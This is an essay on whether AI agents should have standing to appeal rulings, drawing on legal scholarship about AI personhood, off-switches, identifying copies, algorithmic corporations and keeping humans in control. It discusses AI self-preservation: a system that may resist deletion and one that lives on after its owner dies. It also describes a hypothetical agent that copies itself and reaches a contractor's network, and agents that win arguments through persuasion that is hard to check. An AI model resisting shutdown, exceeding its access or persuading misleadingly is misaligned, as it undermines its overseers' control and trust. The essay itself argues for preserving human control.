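A right to be heard for its own sake needs a stronger justification than that hearings improve rulings or reduce protests. The usual justification is that the agent has, or may have, interests that matter in themselves, such as an interest in not suffering, and that anyone with such interests deserves a hearing before a decision that harms them. This argument works only if an adverse ruling would harm those interests and the agent is the right one to speak for them.

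Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, argues in a Jamaica Gleaner article (2025) that it would be "both premature and dangerous" to apply the principle that people owe moral consideration to anything with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. He expects people who believe that AI systems suffer to campaign for their protection, adding a new division to societies already arguing over rights. In an essay covered by eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*, he adds that such beliefs would worsen delusions and exploit people's psychological vulnerabilities.

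These are mainly objections to what people would do if they believed in AI suffering. They don't show that the belief is false, and Suleyman says the limits of current science make claims about AI suffering hard to rebut. But they affect how an appeal should be designed. Willison quotes him as wanting AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI" and doesn't claim to have feelings such as shame or jealousy. An appeal that opens with "I was wrongly excluded" invites readers to imagine a victim, even if the association allows it purely for accuracy, while an appeal in the trader's name avoids this.

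In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) take AI rights seriously but don't argue for granting them to current language models. They judge that these models don't meet the leading criteria for being a natural person in law, the category that covers human beings. They cite sentience and the capacity for self-governance as the criteria, and they don't argue for building systems that would qualify.

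A being whose interests matter does not have to speak for itself. Young children, for example, have rights that adults exercise for them. If an agent had interests, a human guardian could represent them, though the trader would be a poor choice when the trader wants the ruling to stand.

It is also unclear whether a trading ban would harm the agent. It might not matter to the agent at all whether other businesses accept its orders, but the trader's decision to delete it could matter a great deal. Alexander and Simon rely on a similar distinction between a "kill-switch", which destroys a system permanently, and an "off-switch", which suspends it and stores its weights (the numbers set in training) and current state so that someone can restart it.

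The association could therefore require members to keep a copy of an agent, with its memory and logs, until the appeal period ends. It needs this copy anyway to rerun the agent with and without the official's message. If the agent has an interest in continuing to exist, keeping the copy would also protect that interest with almost no extra work.

Copies are a particular problem for the moral argument. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent has interests, and that a hearing is worth 200 if it does. The expected value is 2, which is less than the 4 that a review costs. If the office hears 1,000 identical copies together in one review, the expected value is 2,000, so the hearing seems well worthwhile. An operator could strengthen the claim by running more copies. Anyone who relies on expected value needs a view on whether identical copies have separate interests, and there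 is no agreed answer.

### Due process for AI persons that don't yet exist

Alexander and Simon ask what American law should do if anyone ever builds AI systems that qualify as natural persons. Several prominent people, including Suleyman, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark, argue that AI rights would make it harder to justify switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that rights routinely conflict and that courts have ways of balancing them.

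They weigh the human right to protection from catastrophic harm, which states would still have to uphold, against a hypothetical AI person's right to continue existing. Because a reversible suspension leaves the AI's right largely intact, they compare it to quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial, not to execution. They conclude that procedural due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes something important from a person, would permit a mandatory off-switch in almost every situation relevant to safety. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

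They also defend a version of the safety argument. An advanced system that expects people to delete it at their discretion may resist, while one with rights may cooperate, and they think filing legal papers against a cooperative system is safer than fighting a hostile one. No experiment has tested this argument, which is about systems that don't exist. Opponents could reply that a system might use its rights to gain time. That risk would depend largely on whether people can suspend the system first and hold the hearing afterwards, as quarantine law often allows.

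The paper is more useful for deciding which measures against the shop's agent most need a hearing than for arguing that the agent has standing. It suggests that the harder a measure is to reverse, the more it needs a hearing. By that test, an exclusion that the association can lift calls for much less procedure on the agent's behalf than permanently deleting the agent, although the exclusion can still ruin the trader.

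### Duties, liability and rights as separate things

It may seem that an agent with legal duties should be able to defend itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as those on people. They fear "AI henchmen", agents that do whatever their principals want, legal or not. At least in high-stakes settings such as government, developers would have to design agents to refuse illegal orders.

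They acknowledge that this would be a significant change, because modern law always addresses its commands to human beings, even when it protects animals or regulates companies. The proposal mostly concerns agents more capable than today's, which could do anything an expert can do at a computer. It is meant to complement rules that make developers and users liable for their agents' conduct.

A duty to obey the law doesn't by itself give an AI agent a right to appeal. In this proposal, the duty is meant to protect people from lawless agents, and a design rule can do that without a hearing. But an agent that must judge whether an order is legal will sometimes refuse a lawful order, or obey a lawful order and still face an adverse ruling. A reviewer then needs the records of how the agent reached its judgment.

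*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society assigns to solve practical problems. It argues that a society can assign some of these without others, so duties and rights can be assigned separately. An agent might be subject to sanctions, for example, without having a vote, and might make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

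Their main example is the law of the sea. Someone harmed by a ship can sue the ship itself, and a court can have it arrested and sold to pay the judgment. The law developed this way because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind other companies, not because anyone thinks ships are conscious. Owners who want to defend the ship must appear in court.

That would suit the shop's agent quite well. The association could rule against the agent by name and exclude it, while leaving the defence to the trader. The arrangement would not suit an agent without an owner, such as the one Leibo and colleagues imagine, which earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. They suggest that a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. For such an agent, the association could appoint a person to argue the agent's side,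 as a check on the association's own mistakes.

It could also refuse to admit ownerless agents. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each agent to a legal person, and they want organisations to admit only agents listed on it. This would remove the strongest practical argument for letting agents file in their own names, provided that someone keeps the register up to date when owners die or companies close.

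*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against legal personhood for AI, criticises arguments for AI rights that too readily copy those made for corporations, animals and trees, as if each extension were the next step in the law's progress. The criticism is fair, because the examples of rivers and ships show only that the law can treat a non-human thing as a party. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personality in 2017 because of its place in the life of the local Māori people, and that reason doesn't apply to software that handles purchasing.

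### Which copy is the party

Anyone who files an appeal on an agent's behalf has to say which agent it is. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a hypothetical household to show why this can be difficult. A user lets an agent speed up the home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the agent that approved the connection.

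Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which picks out the agents themselves as lasting units with consistent goals. They think the law will need both, because a penalty deters an agent only if it falls on the one that misbehaved.

An agent needs only thin identification to give evidence or file for its principal. The appeals office needs to know that the log belongs to the shop's agent and that the trader has authorised the appeal. The agent needs thick identification only to file in its own name. Suppose the copy that cancelled the order on 3 March shut down that evening, and the shop now runs a newer version with the same memory. It isn't obvious whether the newer version is the party to the ruling, a witness to it or an unrelated agent that has read the file.

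Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and litigate in its own name. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate, which the managing AI could share with other agents in limited form. Because any agent with too much access could waste the A-corp's money and computing power, the managing AI would have reason to share control only with agents that pursue the same goals. They expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt, leaving survivors that behave like single agents with consistent aims.

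An A-corp would make appeals in an AI agent's own name much more workable. A thousand copies acting under one certificate would be one party with one appeal. The A-corp would also have money to lose, so a deposit could deter weak appeals, which is impossible with an agent that owns nothing. The state could still dissolve the A-corp, as Alexander and Simon point out about corporate persons generally.

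The scheme depends on predictions about markets that don't yet exist. One owner could also create 1,000 A-corps to obtain 1,000 appeals, so the association would have to count appeals by owner. It would then be identifying the party mainly by its human owner, and filing on the principal's behalf would work nearly as well.

### Flooding, persuasion and human control

Opponents of standing have good reason to worry about the number of appeals. Volunteers on the matplotlib project already face what PC Gamer calls a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code, which people paste in or agents submit on their own. When agents file for their principals, the number of principals limits the number of appeals, because each trader needs only one per ruling. That limit disappears when agents file in their own names, though either kind of filing can overload an office.

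Agents may also win arguments they should lose. By Shambaugh's informal estimate, people following the matplotlib affair tended to support the agent when they started from its own blog post, and did so less often when they read his account or the full discussion. He attributes this to the effort it takes to check every claim in a well-written piece. Casual readers are not trained reviewers, but the lesson still applies to an appeals office. The reviewer should read the original records before any argument, and the agent should have to link each claim to a document. A strict length limit would also help, because an agent can write a very long argument with little effort.

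Giving an agent standing to appeal could weaken human control if an appeal gave it a right to keep operating. If the trader wanted to shut the agent down but had to wait 65 days for its appeal, the average time Appeals Centre Europe takes, the procedure would protect the agent from its own principal. An appeal should therefore never stop the principal from switching off or replacing the agent, and an appeal the agent files without the principal should not suspend the ruling.

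The remaining worry is that a trader whose agent is a party in its own right may treat the ruling as the agent's problem, buy a new agent and carry on. Air Canada similarly tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot said. The association can prevent this by recording every ruling against the principal as well as the agent, so that replacing the agent doesn't clear the trader's record. This rule has a drawback, but it also gives the trader who wants to escape a three-year contract a reason to appeal a wrongful ruling.

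### A notice of error

The association could let an agent do more than supply evidence without giving it standing to appeal. The agent could send a notice that a ruling rests on a mistake, naming the fact it disputes and attaching the record that contradicts it. A person would read the notice and decide whether to open a review. The agent would have no right to a hearing or a reply, and the notice would not suspend the ruling.

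This handles most of the hard cases. If the trader is in hospital, the association learns of the 2 March log entry from the notice. An agent with no other channel can object while people remain in charge. The workload is also manageable, since reading 1,000 notices at one minute each takes about 17 hours, compared with 167 for full reviews.

The case of the unwilling trader remains difficult because the agent would be disclosing the trader's records against the trader's wishes. Traders might not trust an agent with their business if it could do that freely. The association could settle this in its membership contract by requiring members to let agents disclose records that bear directly on a ruling and nothing else. It could also send the trader a copy of every notice so that the agent can't report on the trader in secret.

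If all 1,000 copies send the same notice, the association should not count the notices as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. But the notices do identify 1,000 rulings that may share a fault. A reviewer could check the timing evidence in a random sample of 50 rulings before deciding whether to reopen the rest.
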